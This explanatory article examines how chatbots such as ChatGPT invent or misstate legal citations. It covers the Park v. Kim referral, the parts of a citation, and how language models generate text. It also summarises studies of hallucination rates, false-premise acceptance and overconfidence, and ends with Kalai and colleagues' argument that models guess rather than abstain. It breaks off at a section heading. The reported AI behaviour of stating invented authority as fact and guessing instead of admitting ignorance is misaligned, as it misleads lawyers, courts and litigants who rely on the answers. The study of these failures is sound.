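# Invented and inconsistent legal citations from chatbots, and what criticising the answer can correct

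## What a legal citation claims, and how a chatbot comes to write one

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer legal questions in fluent prose, and they sometimes support their answers with court decisions that do not exist. In September 2023 a lawyer, Jae Lee, filed a brief that cited two decisions with the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, a federal court in New York. The judges could not find one of them, supposedly a 2014 New York state decision cited as *Matter of Bourguignon*, "114 A.D.3d 947", and ordered her to send a copy. Lee replied that she could not. She had searched at length for a case on workers' compensation, found nothing, and turned to ChatGPT, which suggested this one. In January 2024 the court referred her to its disciplinary panel in a decision called *Park v. Kim*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings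 Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*, a post on a law professors' blog that reprints much of the opinion, counted it as the thirteenth such case its author had seen in a year. A user who doubts an answer like the one Lee received can object to it in the chat. Objecting often improves the answer, but it can also make the answer worse or bring a false assurance that the case is real. What an objection can correct depends on what a citation claims and how the chatbot came to write it.

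### The parts of a citation

To lawyers, an authority is a source of law, such as a court decision or a statute, that supports a legal proposition. A citation refers to an authority in a standard format that lets anyone in a law library find it, according to a guide from Boston College. The decision in Lee's case is cited as *Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610 (2d Cir. 2024).

Minhye Park and David Dennis Kim were the parties, and Justia's *Lawyer Facing Discipline After Using ChatGPT To Cite Non-Existent Case* (2024) describes the underlying suit as one for medical malpractice. The numbers after the names show where the decision is printed. Publishers print court decisions in series of books called reporters. They number the volumes consecutively and, according to SC4's *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation*, begin a new series when the numbers grow too high. "F.4th" is the fourth series of the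 Federal Reporter, 91 is the volume, and 610 is the page on which the decision begins. The brackets give the court and the year. A writer who relies on one passage adds its page number. In an annotated example from Salisbury University, "60 F.3d 913, 915" refers to page 915 of a decision that starts on page 913. Even lawyers can misread these abbreviations. One who filed invented opinions in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of the kind, testified that he took "F.3d" to mean "federal district, third department", according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

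Set beside the real citation, the invented one has every part that it should have.

| Part | Real citation | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Park v. Kim | Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Servs., Inc. |
| Volume | 91 | 114 |
| Reporter | F.4th (Federal Reporter, fourth series) | A.D.3d (New York's Appellate Division Reports, third series) |
| First page | 610 | 947 |
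| Court | 2d Cir. (Second Circuit) | 3d Dep't (Third Department of New York's Appellate Division) |
| Year | 2024 | 2014 |

The reporter and court in the right-hand column are real, so even a reader who knows the citation format perfectly cannot tell from the citation alone that the case does not exist.

### What the writer of a citation asserts

Suppose a lawyer writes that attorneys must read the cases they cite, and puts *Park v. Kim* after the sentence. She is claiming four things: that the decision exists, that it says this, that it is still good law, and that it applies in this court and to these facts. Any of these can be false while the others are true, and each has to be checked differently.

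The easiest claim to check is that the cited decision exists. A person with no legal training can look up the address in the citation and see whether it leads to the decision. The Second Circuit's judges checked only this for Lee's citation, because without a decision there was nothing else to examine.

To check what a decision says, someone has to read it and separate its holding from the rest. LawProse, a site on legal writing, defines a holding as an appellate court's determination of a point of law pivotal to its decision. Everything else in the opinion is dictum, which may persuade a later court but does not bind it. In *Park v. Kim*, the appeals court upheld the dismissal of Park's suit because, according to Midpage's *Park v. Kim*, a summary in a case database, she had wilfully disobeyed orders to disclose evidence. Her lawyer, Lee, cited an invented case later, during the appeal,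 and was referred for discipline as a result. A reader who saw both outcomes in one opinion could easily cite it, wrongly, for the rule that a court may dismiss a suit because the lawyer invented a case. The decision is sound authority for the duty to read one's cases, because the judges based the referral on that duty. They derived it from Rule 11, the federal rule under which a lawyer who files a paper certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. It is harder to say whether their further remark, that a lawyer needs no special court rule on artificial intelligence to know that her filings must be accurate, is holding or dictum.

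Summaries do not settle such points. According to Midpage, Lee admitted that she had not verified the case. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, she admits that she generated the citation with ChatGPT, but the judges infer that she made no inquiry, writing "it appears".

A real decision, accurately described, may no longer have legal force. A higher court can reverse it on appeal, a later decision by the same court or a higher one can overrule it by rejecting its rule, and a legislature can replace the rule by statute. A guide from West Texas A&M University reserves the phrase "good law" for cases that later ones have not reversed, overruled, superseded or criticised, which is a little strict, since a decision can survive criticism. One rule that lost its force comes from *Vega* (2015), in which the Second Circuit required workers who alleged discrimination to show a "materially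 adverse change" in the terms of their employment. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* that a worker who complains of, say, a transfer need not show that the harm was significant. The Second Circuit later heard an appeal from a ruling made under the old test shortly before *Muldrow*. Anyone who quotes that test from *Vega* today can misstate the law even if the volume, page and wording are all correct.

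Lawyers look for such changes in a citator, an index that lists the later decisions and other works that cite a given case. According to a textbook passage quoted in Jenkins Law Library's *Case Verification*, citators trace the case's own history through the courts, show whether later cases have overruled or limited it, and lead to further material on the same doctrine. The main ones are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, which belong to the commercial databases Lexis, Westlaw and Bloomberg Law. Emory University notes that free sites seldom include a citator, though Google Scholar has a "how cited" tab that does some of what a citator does. The coloured flags beside a case "only offer clues", according to Stanford's Robert Crown Law Library, and Vanderbilt University advises checking a critical case in a second citator, because the editors and algorithms behind each one make mistakes. Free databases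 call for even more caution. For *Park v. Kim*, Midpage shows a history with no items yet, which may only mean that nobody has filled it in, and Counsel Stack shows that 70 later documents cite the case, a count that would include any that criticise it.

Whether a court must follow a decision depends first on which court issued it. A court must follow binding authority, which comes from the courts above it in its own jurisdiction. It may follow persuasive authority, which comes from elsewhere, if the reasoning convinces it. Scalia Law's *First Year Legal Research Guide* also counts secondary sources, such as treatises, as persuasive. DocMcKee's *Mandatory Authority* gives the example of the Texas Supreme Court, which all courts in Texas must follow and courts in Mississippi can ignore. Similarly, *Park v. Kim*, a Second Circuit decision, binds the federal trial courts in that circuit (New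 York, Connecticut and Vermont) but is only persuasive in California. Not all of a court's rulings are binding. The Second Circuit's *Summary Order* (2023) in *Smart Study* opens with a notice that rulings of its type have no precedential effect, although lawyers may cite them.

What a decision supports also depends on its facts. Lee was a licensed attorney, and the judges relied on that when they refused to excuse her. Anyone who cites the decision against a self-represented litigant, a person in court without a lawyer, has to argue that the same duty applies. The opinion offers some support for that argument, because it quotes a notice from a Missouri federal court that holds self-represented parties responsible for what they file. But *Park v. Kim* did not decide the question, and a citation without explanation doesn't show that.

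### How a chat model writes

ChatGPT is a chat interface to a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Harry Surden's 2024 essay for lawyers, *ChatGPT, AI Large Language Models, and Law*, explains the procedure. The models he names are now outdated, but chat models still work on the same principle.

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words; "computer" might split into "com", "put" and "ter". Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, written P(next token | all the text so far). In Surden's account, the vocabulary has more than 50,000 entries. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and "tree" a very low one. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. The choice is deliberately somewhat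 random, so the same question can produce differently worded answers. Each token depends on those already written, so the opening words of an answer influence the rest.

The probabilities come from training. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Developers run it through an enormous collection of documents, including web pages, books and legal opinions, and at each point the model predicts the next word. After a wrong guess, the software adjusts the parameters slightly so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable in similar contexts. Over billions of documents, the model learns grammar, a great many facts, and the conventions of particular kinds of writing, including the form of a legal citation. In legal documents a page number always follows "114 A.D.3d", so a number is by far the most likely continuation. The model will supply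 one, but prediction alone does not include looking it up in volume 114.

A model at this stage continues text well but answers questions badly. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI trained its model further in two ways. First, it hired contractors to write good answers to thousands of questions and instructions, and trained the model on those examples. Then it had the model produce several answers to the same prompt, asked people to pick the best and the worst, and used their choices to build a second model that scores answers. Training the chat model on those scores pushed it towards answers that people were likely to prefer. People often prefer accurate answers, but someone who rates an answer without looking up the case it cites may prefer an inaccurate one.

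The model predicts from a body of text called its context. In a chat, this includes the latest question, the earlier messages, the model's own earlier replies, and the part of the current reply it has already written, so a false citation in the first answer becomes part of the input to the second. The context has a maximum size, which Surden says grew from roughly 2,500 words in the first versions of GPT-4 to a million or more in an experimental Google model of early 2024. Surden warns that answers about a text longer than the limit become unreliable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a 2024 keynote address, Surden also tells lawyers and judges that wording a question differently can lead to a starkly different response.

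All this describes a model answering from what training left in its parameters. Surden compares that to looking into a compressed database, though the comparison is loose because the program has no stored file of decisions to consult. He writes that a model answering this way is more likely to hallucinate, that is, to state something false or unsupported as fact. With retrieval, the system first searches a collection of documents, such as the web or a legal database, and adds what it finds to the context alongside the user's question, so that the model predicts its answer with the source text available. Users can do the same by hand when they paste a statute into the chat. Legal research products such as Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's CoCounsel use retrieval to connect a general model to the publisher's own collection. Surden expects retrieval to make answers much more accurate, and he explains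 how it would do so but gives no measurements. He also cautions that the legal products still make the same sort of mistakes.

Retrieval helps more with some of the four claims in a citation than with others. A search that finds the decision is strong evidence that it exists, and provides the text needed to check what it says. Whether the search also shows that the decision still stands depends on what else it returns, since a 2015 copy of *Vega* contains no warning about *Muldrow*. The model must still work out whether the decision applies to the user's court and facts, and can get that wrong even with the right text in its context. The user often cannot see the search, so two answers with equally confident citations may have been produced in quite different ways.

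### Critique, bare and informed

A critique is a later message in the conversation that objects to, questions or corrects the model's answer. The model computes its next reply from the original question, its first answer and the critique, and its parameters do not change. At most, the provider may use the conversation to train a future model. Surden notes that some consumer services say they might do this.

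Critiques differ in the information they add. Suppose a New York employee asks whether she can sue over a discriminatory transfer, and the chatbot, citing *Vega*, tells her that she must show a materially adverse change. If she replies "Are you sure?", she is making a bare challenge, which signals doubt but adds no information. If the system does not search, any correction has to come from what the model learned in training. If she instead replies that the Supreme Court changed the test in *Muldrow* in 2024, and pastes in the passage, she is making an informed critique, which names the error or supplies a fact, rule or text that the answer missed. She is doing by hand what retrieval does automatically, but she has to know of *Muldrow* or find it herself.

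## The kinds of false authority, and how often they occur

An informed critique has to name the error, and a citation can be wrong in several ways. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used American cases in which courts discussed false citations to sort the errors into five kinds. Their list omits two others that can mislead a reader just as badly. It is harder to say how often the errors occur, since published rates for chatbots range from about 1% to 88%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

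### What can be wrong with a citation

A non-existent citation does not match any real decision. In a federal case in Nevada, for example, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist.

In a case name mismatch, the citation pairs a case name with the reference for a different decision. A lawyer who was suing Colgate-Palmolive in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.*, supposedly a 2019 state decision, with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York. Because the number leads to a real decision, a reader checking in a hurry can miss the error unless they also compare the names.

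A citation can also give the wrong page of the right decision. Liu and colleagues give the example of "830 F.3d at 511", where the original brief had 514. Even a three-page error can matter, because some opinions run to dozens of pages and a judge who cannot find the passage may not go looking for it. A federal court in Ohio told a lawyer who had given no page numbers that it would disregard case citations without them.

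A misquotation quotes words that are not in the decision. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* on the power of courts "to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". Those words sound like a court's, but they are not in *Chambers*. A misquotation can change the rule, or it can leave the meaning intact, as when "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions".

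Misrepresented content is the hardest of the five to see. A defence lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real and correctly cited Pennsylvania decision, for the rule that a defamation plaintiff must show exactly what the statement was and where it came from. The decision contains nothing on that point. The distortion is often slighter. To make realistic examples, Liu and colleagues had a language model alter true statements of law, for instance by reversing which side bears the burden of proof or by turning something a court must do into something it may do. A reader who knows only what the case was about would accept most of these. Even experts can be unsure about some of them. A second reviewer checked 40 of the altered statements and agreed with the first on 95% of them, and both considered the rest borderline.

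The two missing kinds are overruled cases and cases from the wrong jurisdiction. These cases are real and contain what the writer attributes to them, but they mislead readers when the writer presents an overruled rule as current law, as with the old test from *Vega*, or a case from another jurisdiction as binding.

Each kind breaks one of the four claims that a citation makes.

| Kind of error | Claim that fails | What the reader has to look at |
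|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | The decision exists | The address |
| Case name mismatch | The decision exists, as cited | The address and the names |
| Wrong page | It says this, on that page | The cited page |
| Misquotation | It says this, in these words | The wording of the opinion |
| Misrepresented content | It says this | The reasoning of the opinion |
| Overruled case | It is still good law | Later decisions and statutes |
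| Wrong jurisdiction | It applies in this court | The issuing court and its place in the hierarchy |

Lawyers and researchers often use two broader terms. Fabricated authority is a case, statute or quotation that does not exist, so it includes the non-existent citation and the invented quotation. Misrepresented authority is a real source cited for something it does not say or support. The overruled case fits neither term well, because the source is real and accurately reported, and only the claim that it is current law is false. A mismatch can fall under either term, because it may be a real case with the wrong reference or an invented case name with a real reference. A single citation can also combine several kinds, such as a wrong name and an invented quotation.

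Lawyers made the same kinds of errors before ChatGPT existed, so none of these errors proves that a machine wrote the document. Liu and colleagues came across more than ten in appellate briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021. One brief cited volume 216 instead of volume 276, and another quoted "so theoretical and broad" where the Supreme Court had written "so abstract and sweeping". They also mention a 2009 order from Puerto Rico about a made-up citation. Made-up citations were rare, though, and a mistyped volume number can usually be traced to a case that the writer had read.

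### What the models of 2023 knew about real cases

The first systematic measurements were of models that their makers have since replaced. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, along with Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They drew 5,000 decisions each from the Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts, where trials take place, and ran more than 800,000 queries in all.

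"Large Legal Fictions" distinguishes output that contradicts the text in the user's prompt, output that departs from the training documents, and output that contradicts the facts of the world, and it measures only the last. It uses fourteen tasks at three levels of difficulty. The easy tasks were to say whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the opinion. The harder tasks were to say whether the court affirmed or reversed, quote the opinion, name a precedent it cites, and give the year in which the Supreme Court overruled the case. The hardest were to say whether two decisions agree with each other, and to state a case's facts, procedural position, later history, central question and holding.

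For nine tasks the researchers had records to compare with the answers. They set the models to give their most probable answer every time and calculated:

hallucination rate = answers that differ from the record ÷ questions asked

Refusals counted towards the number of questions asked but not as errors. For the other five tasks no such records existed, so the researchers asked each question twice, with the usual randomness switched on, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. In one pair, the first answer described the holding of an 1889 case as a limit on what an insurer owes for a lost ship, and the second described it as a rule on when foreign companies can sue in federal court, so at least one must be false. Two answers that agree can also both be false, so this method gives only a minimum error rate.

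On the tasks with records, the error rate ran from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The much-quoted "at least 58%" is therefore the best model's result, averaged over tasks on which its error rate varied widely.

| Task (GPT-4, % of questions) | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong court | 0 | 49 | 83 |
| Wrong citation | 69 | 47 | 27 |
| Declined to give a citation | 18 | 53 | 73 |
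| Wrong author | 80 | 96 | 92 |
| False quotation | 85 | 64 | 74 |
| Contradictory holdings (a minimum) | 60 | 83 | 77 |

The zero in the first row means little, because the questions included the citation and only Supreme Court decisions appear in *U.S. Reports*. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong citations for district court cases than for Supreme Court cases, but only because it declined to answer most of the time. The two citation rows for the district courts add up to nearly all the questions, leaving almost no correct answers, so the lower error rate doesn't show that GPT-4 knew those citations better.

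The figures in the table, except those for holdings, come from prompts that contained three worked examples. Without the examples, GPT-4 declined to quote from 69% of the Supreme Court cases, and its rate of false quotations fell from 85% to 31%.

Some of the tasks bear on the two kinds of error that Liu and colleagues leave out. GPT-4 gave the wrong year of overruling for 73% of 279 Supreme Court cases that the Court had expressly overruled, and the other models did worse. This test is stricter than a user needs, since a model might know that a case was overruled but not when. All four models performed at or near chance when asked whether two decisions agreed. A model that cannot identify which court decided a case also has a poor basis for saying whom the case binds.

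Dahl and colleagues asked chatbots whether invented cases, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, were real. GPT-3.5 accepted between 66% and 97% of them, depending on the level of court. Its near-perfect score on real cases, which had made checking existence look like the easiest task, therefore came mostly from answering yes to everything. GPT-4 accepted at most 7% of the invented cases. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards denial. That seems too harsh, because GPT-4 also recognised at least 76% of the real cases when asked with the same wording. However, a name like SolarFlare Technologies may be easier to doubt than one a chatbot has made up to suit the question.

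All four models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on cases from the district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin. Among the courts of appeals, they did comparatively well on the First, Second, Third and Ninth Circuits, which include New England, New York, Pennsylvania and California, and tended to do worse in the middle of the country. They did worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, although lawyers consider it highly influential. Among Supreme Court decisions, three of the models did much better on the most prominent tenth, measured by how central a case is in the network of citations. Errors were most frequent for the oldest and newest decisions and least frequent for those from 1953 to 1969. The models were therefore least reliable for people with ordinary disputes under recent local rulings.

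### False premises and misplaced confidence

People who are new to a subject often ask questions that contain a mistake. Dahl and colleagues tested two kinds of these questions. One asked what a named judge had argued in a dissent when that judge had not dissented. ChatGPT had already invented a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision on same-sex marriage. The other asked in which year the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it had never overruled. An answer passed if it did not supply the requested argument or year.

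GPT-4 accepted the false dissent in 69% of the Supreme Court cases and 84% of the appeals cases, and it gave a year for 53% of the overrulings that never happened. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise. GPT-3.5 accepted the false dissents about half as often as GPT-4 did, so the stronger model was not always the safer one. Llama 2 almost never accepted a false premise, but only because it often replied that a real case or judge did not exist, which the scoring counted as a pass.

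An objection to an answer can also contain a false premise. For example, a user who asks when the courts overruled a case that is still valid is implicitly suggesting an error to the model.

The researchers also tested whether the models' confidence predicted their accuracy. They measured confidence by sampling ten answers to the same question, with randomness on, and counting how many matched the model's most probable answer. If nine out of ten match, confidence is 90%, and a well-calibrated model should be right about 90% of the time on such questions. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, E[|confidence − accuracy|]. It was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4's confidence was therefore off by 19 percentage points on average, although it made the fewest errors.

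All four models tended towards overconfidence, especially on the harder tasks and the lower courts. A later statistical adjustment reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to about 0.05 or less for every model, but for Llama 2 it did this by lowering its confidence on everything. Confidence here means how consistently a model repeats its answer, which does not directly measure how sure the answer sounds. Users of these models therefore could not assume that an answer was true because they got the same one when they asked again.

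### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Lawyers and litigants more often ask a chatbot to write something than to answer a quiz about a given case. Liu and colleagues tested drafting. They collected court filings that contained false citations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave all 92 prompts to each of eight ChatGPT models that had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. One prompt requests an objection, with citations to relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman should have to pay court fees. It then describes her circumstances, including a joint bank account that pays for the household expenses of a family of five.

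The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, and in Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its address. Around 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose again, reaching 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

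The cause of the rise is less clear. The description of the experiment leaves out whether the models could search the web, so the result is hard to apply to a ChatGPT user today. A model that searches before it cites might do much better than 6.57%, and one that works from its training alone might match it. The experiment does refute the expectation that each new model would make fewer false citations than the last.

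The 6.57% figure also leaves out most of the kinds in the table above. A brief that cites ten real cases by their correct names counts as having no errors, even if it misquotes two of them and misrepresents a third. Liu and colleagues call their definition a conservative lower bound for this reason.

The error rates of 58% and 6.57% can't be compared directly because the two studies measured different things. The 58% is a share of questions about cases the researchers chose, most of which few people have heard of. It also covers matters such as who wrote the opinion, which seldom appear in a brief. The 6.57% is a share of citations, and the model could keep to cases it knew because it chose them itself. Both studies tested versions of GPT-3.5, which allows a rough check. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 in the 2024 study, so its rate there was above 58%, but in the drafting test it was around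 25%. Much of the apparent progress therefore comes from the difference in what was measured. A fairer comparison stays within the drafting test, where the rate fell by about three quarters between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1.

A reader of a brief cares less about the rate per citation than about how many false citations the brief contains, and that depends on its length as well:

expected false citations = citations in the document × error rate

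If a document cites five cases and the error rate is 10%, the expected number of false citations is 0.5. If a later model halves the rate but cites fifteen cases, the expected number rises to 0.75. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document. This would cancel the improvement since GPT-3.5 only if GPT-5.1 cited almost four times as many cases as GPT-3.5 did.

Even a low error rate can put at least one false citation in a large share of briefs, because the chance rises quickly with the number of citations. If errors are independent, it is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ for n citations and an error rate of r. Eight models, 92 prompts and 8,000 citations work out at about eleven citations per document. At that length, a rate of 1.23% gives a 13% chance of at least one false citation, and 6.57% gives 53%. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures.

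Newer models also cite less familiar cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had each been cited more than 500 times, which makes them landmarks. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. Less famous cases can fit the user's facts better, but a reader is less likely to recognise them and may find them harder to look up. Citing them doesn't seem to explain the rise in errors, since GPT-4o cited the widest range of cases and had the lowest error rate.

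*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports results for models after GPT-5.1, but on a different task that is closer to misrepresented content. Each model reads a passage from a court opinion that cites a real case, with the description of that case's holding blanked out, and is offered five holdings to choose from. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer. Six chat models still picked one of the holdings in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of those items. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were among those in between.

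These figures also don't measure how often models make errors when drafting, because the prompt includes plausible wrong answers. Demir ran the models at low reasoning settings, so a stronger configuration might do better. But all six models tended to attach a wrong holding to a real case, and a test that checks only for invented cases would miss every such error.

### What the court records count

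The public hears about the problem mostly through court cases. Damien Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material from an AI system. A July 2025 article listed on the site put the total at 160, and by 17 May 2026 it had reached 1,455. Demir, writing in October 2026, gives 2,203, of which 1,264 date from 2026. The total had therefore risen by 748 since May, in less than five months, or about five a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions found late.

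Charlotin labels the errors in each case. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten items of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven items of misrepresented case law. Many entries are less precise. One from Western Australia lists only "fictitious authorities", and the judges in that case merely suspected that the man had used a program like ChatGPT. Some entries have nothing to do with citations, such as one about a Brazilian lawyer who submitted a fable he had written with ChatGPT.

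According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. Many of these matters must also involve invented cases, as *Mata* does. The true share of misrepresentation may well be higher, because it is harder to detect than an invented case. But a judge who has found one invented case may read the remaining citations more carefully than usual.

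Counts like these cannot yield an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs people wrote with a chatbot and filed without trouble. The database also omits false citations that no judge or opponent noticed, and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. It doesn't include chatbot answers that never reached a court, such as one that led a tenant to give up a good claim by citing a case against her.

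For the same reason, growth in the count does not mean that chatbots are getting worse. If people file 10,000 chatbot-written briefs one year and 100,000 the next, and the share with a false citation falls from 25% to 5%, the number of faulty briefs still doubles, from 2,500 to 5,000. The count would also rise if judges became more vigilant or the database became better known. Liu and colleagues combined Charlotin's data with their own, found over 1,000 faulty filings, and plotted the running total beside the models' error rates. The total, which can only go up, kept rising when GPT-4o brought the error rate down to its lowest point.

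## Why a model invents an authority instead of saying it has none

Jae Lee asked ChatGPT for a workers' compensation case after failing to find one herself. ChatGPT had none to offer, but it produced a complete citation instead of saying so. Any chat model can abstain, which means admitting in a sentence that it has no answer or no supporting authority. Models abstain less often than they should, partly because of what they can and cannot learn from text, and partly because of how developers grade them afterwards.

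### What a model can learn and what it has to memorise

The form of a citation hardly varies, so a model learns it easily in training. Because volume numbers rise over time, the model can also learn that volume 114 of "A.D.3d" goes with 2014. The invented citation for *Matter of Bourguignon* has the correct form and a volume number that matches its year.

Which decision begins on page 947 of that volume depends on how many pages the earlier opinions happened to fill, so it can't be worked out from the parties' names or the legal issue. A model working without a search has the fact only if it memorised it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, even with error-free training text, one-off details lead to unavoidable errors, whereas recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

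In an early account for lawyers, Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, described a model's knowledge of the law as word strings memorised in its parameters, "often incomplete and largely incorrect". "Largely incorrect" no longer fits the best models. In each of 406 questions, Demir gave models only the citation of a real case and asked them to pick its holding from five options. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 34.7%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 74.4%. If each model had either memorised a holding or guessed blindly, Gemini had memorised about 68% of them and GPT-4o-mini about 18%. Some later court had cited and summarised each of these cases, so a sample of all decisions would probably give lower figures. Even Gemini's memory has gaps, and a model can complete the form of a citation equally easily whether or not it has memorised the case.

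### From telling statements apart to producing them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation has another title and dates from 2001. Like an invented case citation, each answer contained the kinds of details a real one would have.

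The paper's mathematical argument is about the base model, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to be a chatbot. The argument compares writing statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid.

Take all plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now set a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which does badly on this test must also write errors:

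error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The inequality follows from the two mistakes that a classifier can make. If it labels an error as valid, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will write it at least that often. If it labels valid statements as errors, the model has given them too little probability, and a well-calibrated model must put the missing probability on other statements below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can receive at most |V|/|E| of it, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test.

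For an arbitrary fact, the wrong answers far outnumber the right one, so |V|/|E| is small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, and a case in a 1,000-page volume has 999 wrong page numbers. When nothing in the training text separates the right page from the others, the error rate on the test is near one half, and the error rate in writing approaches 100%.

The argument depends most on the assumption that the model is calibrated, and there is a reason to expect this of base models. Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the text that actually occurs. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little probability as a group, scaling all their probabilities up or down would improve the fit, so training tends to remove the gap. OpenAI published a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in 2023 that supports this. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy well,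 but less well after further training.

### What facts seen once reveal

How much a model doesn't know depends on how many facts its training text omits. Nobody can count those facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much is missing from the number of facts that appear exactly once. Suppose someone copies 100 citations at random from legal documents, and 20 of them are to cases that appear only once in the list. The chance that the next citation is to a case not yet on the list is then roughly 20%.

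Kalai and colleagues apply this to training text. They call a question a singleton if the text answers it exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number N of training examples. For arbitrary facts, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has.

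With invented numbers, suppose that the training text contains 100 million statements of where a case is printed, and that 20 million of them concern cases mentioned only once. The singleton rate is 0.20. With 999 wrong pages for each case, 2/m is about 0.002. The third term is about 0.015, and a slightly miscalibrated model might have a δ of 0.02. The base model's error rate on such questions is then at least

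0.20 − 0.002 − 0.015 − 0.02 ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

The guarantee weakens quickly with less data. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to 6%.

The once-mentioned cases are used to estimate how often a question will concern a case that the text never mentions, and the model errs on those questions. The 16% is not the share of once-mentioned cases that models get wrong, and a model may have memorised all of them.

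Such a model could avoid all errors by abstaining whenever it lacked the answer. But a calibrated base model imitates its training text, so it abstains about as often as the writers of that text did. When lawyers look for a case and find nothing, they seldom say so. They leave the point out or argue it without authority. In legal documents, a citation almost always follows a proposition of law and the word "See".

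### How well the argument fits the law

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has a single correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, and that there is only one way to write that answer. It also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text answers. Kalai and colleagues regard some of this as unrealistic, but expect real text and real users to produce more errors. For example, a model can repeat false statements from its training text. *Park v. Kim* prints the invented *Bourguignon* citation in full, so training on that opinion exposes a model to the citation in a real judgment.

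Some features of legal research make errors less likely. Users usually ask for a case that supports a proposition, not for the page number of a named case, and a well-settled proposition may have hundreds of supporting cases. The model can then pick one that its training text mentions often. In the drafting test by Liu and colleagues, half of GPT-3.5's citations were to landmark cases. The theorem is therefore of little use for estimating the error rate in a brief. It is more useful for predicting where the errors will fall, and its predictions are consistent with the 2024 measurements by Dahl and colleagues, in which the models did best on prominent Supreme Court decisions and worst on district court decisions.

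The argument also explains only some of the ways an authority can be false. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on an earlier version of the argument by Kalai and Vempala, points out that this version counts anything in the distribution of documents as a fact, with no further notion of truth. By that definition, a model that repeats the old test from *Vega* is not hallucinating, because many genuine opinions contain it. The 2025 paper does separate valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains only valid ones, so it doesn't account for outdated law either. The argument also doesn't fit misrepresented holdings well, because what a court decided is not arbitrary in the way a page number is, and a model that knows the facts and the area of law can often make a good guess at it.

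### Why further training does not remove the guessing

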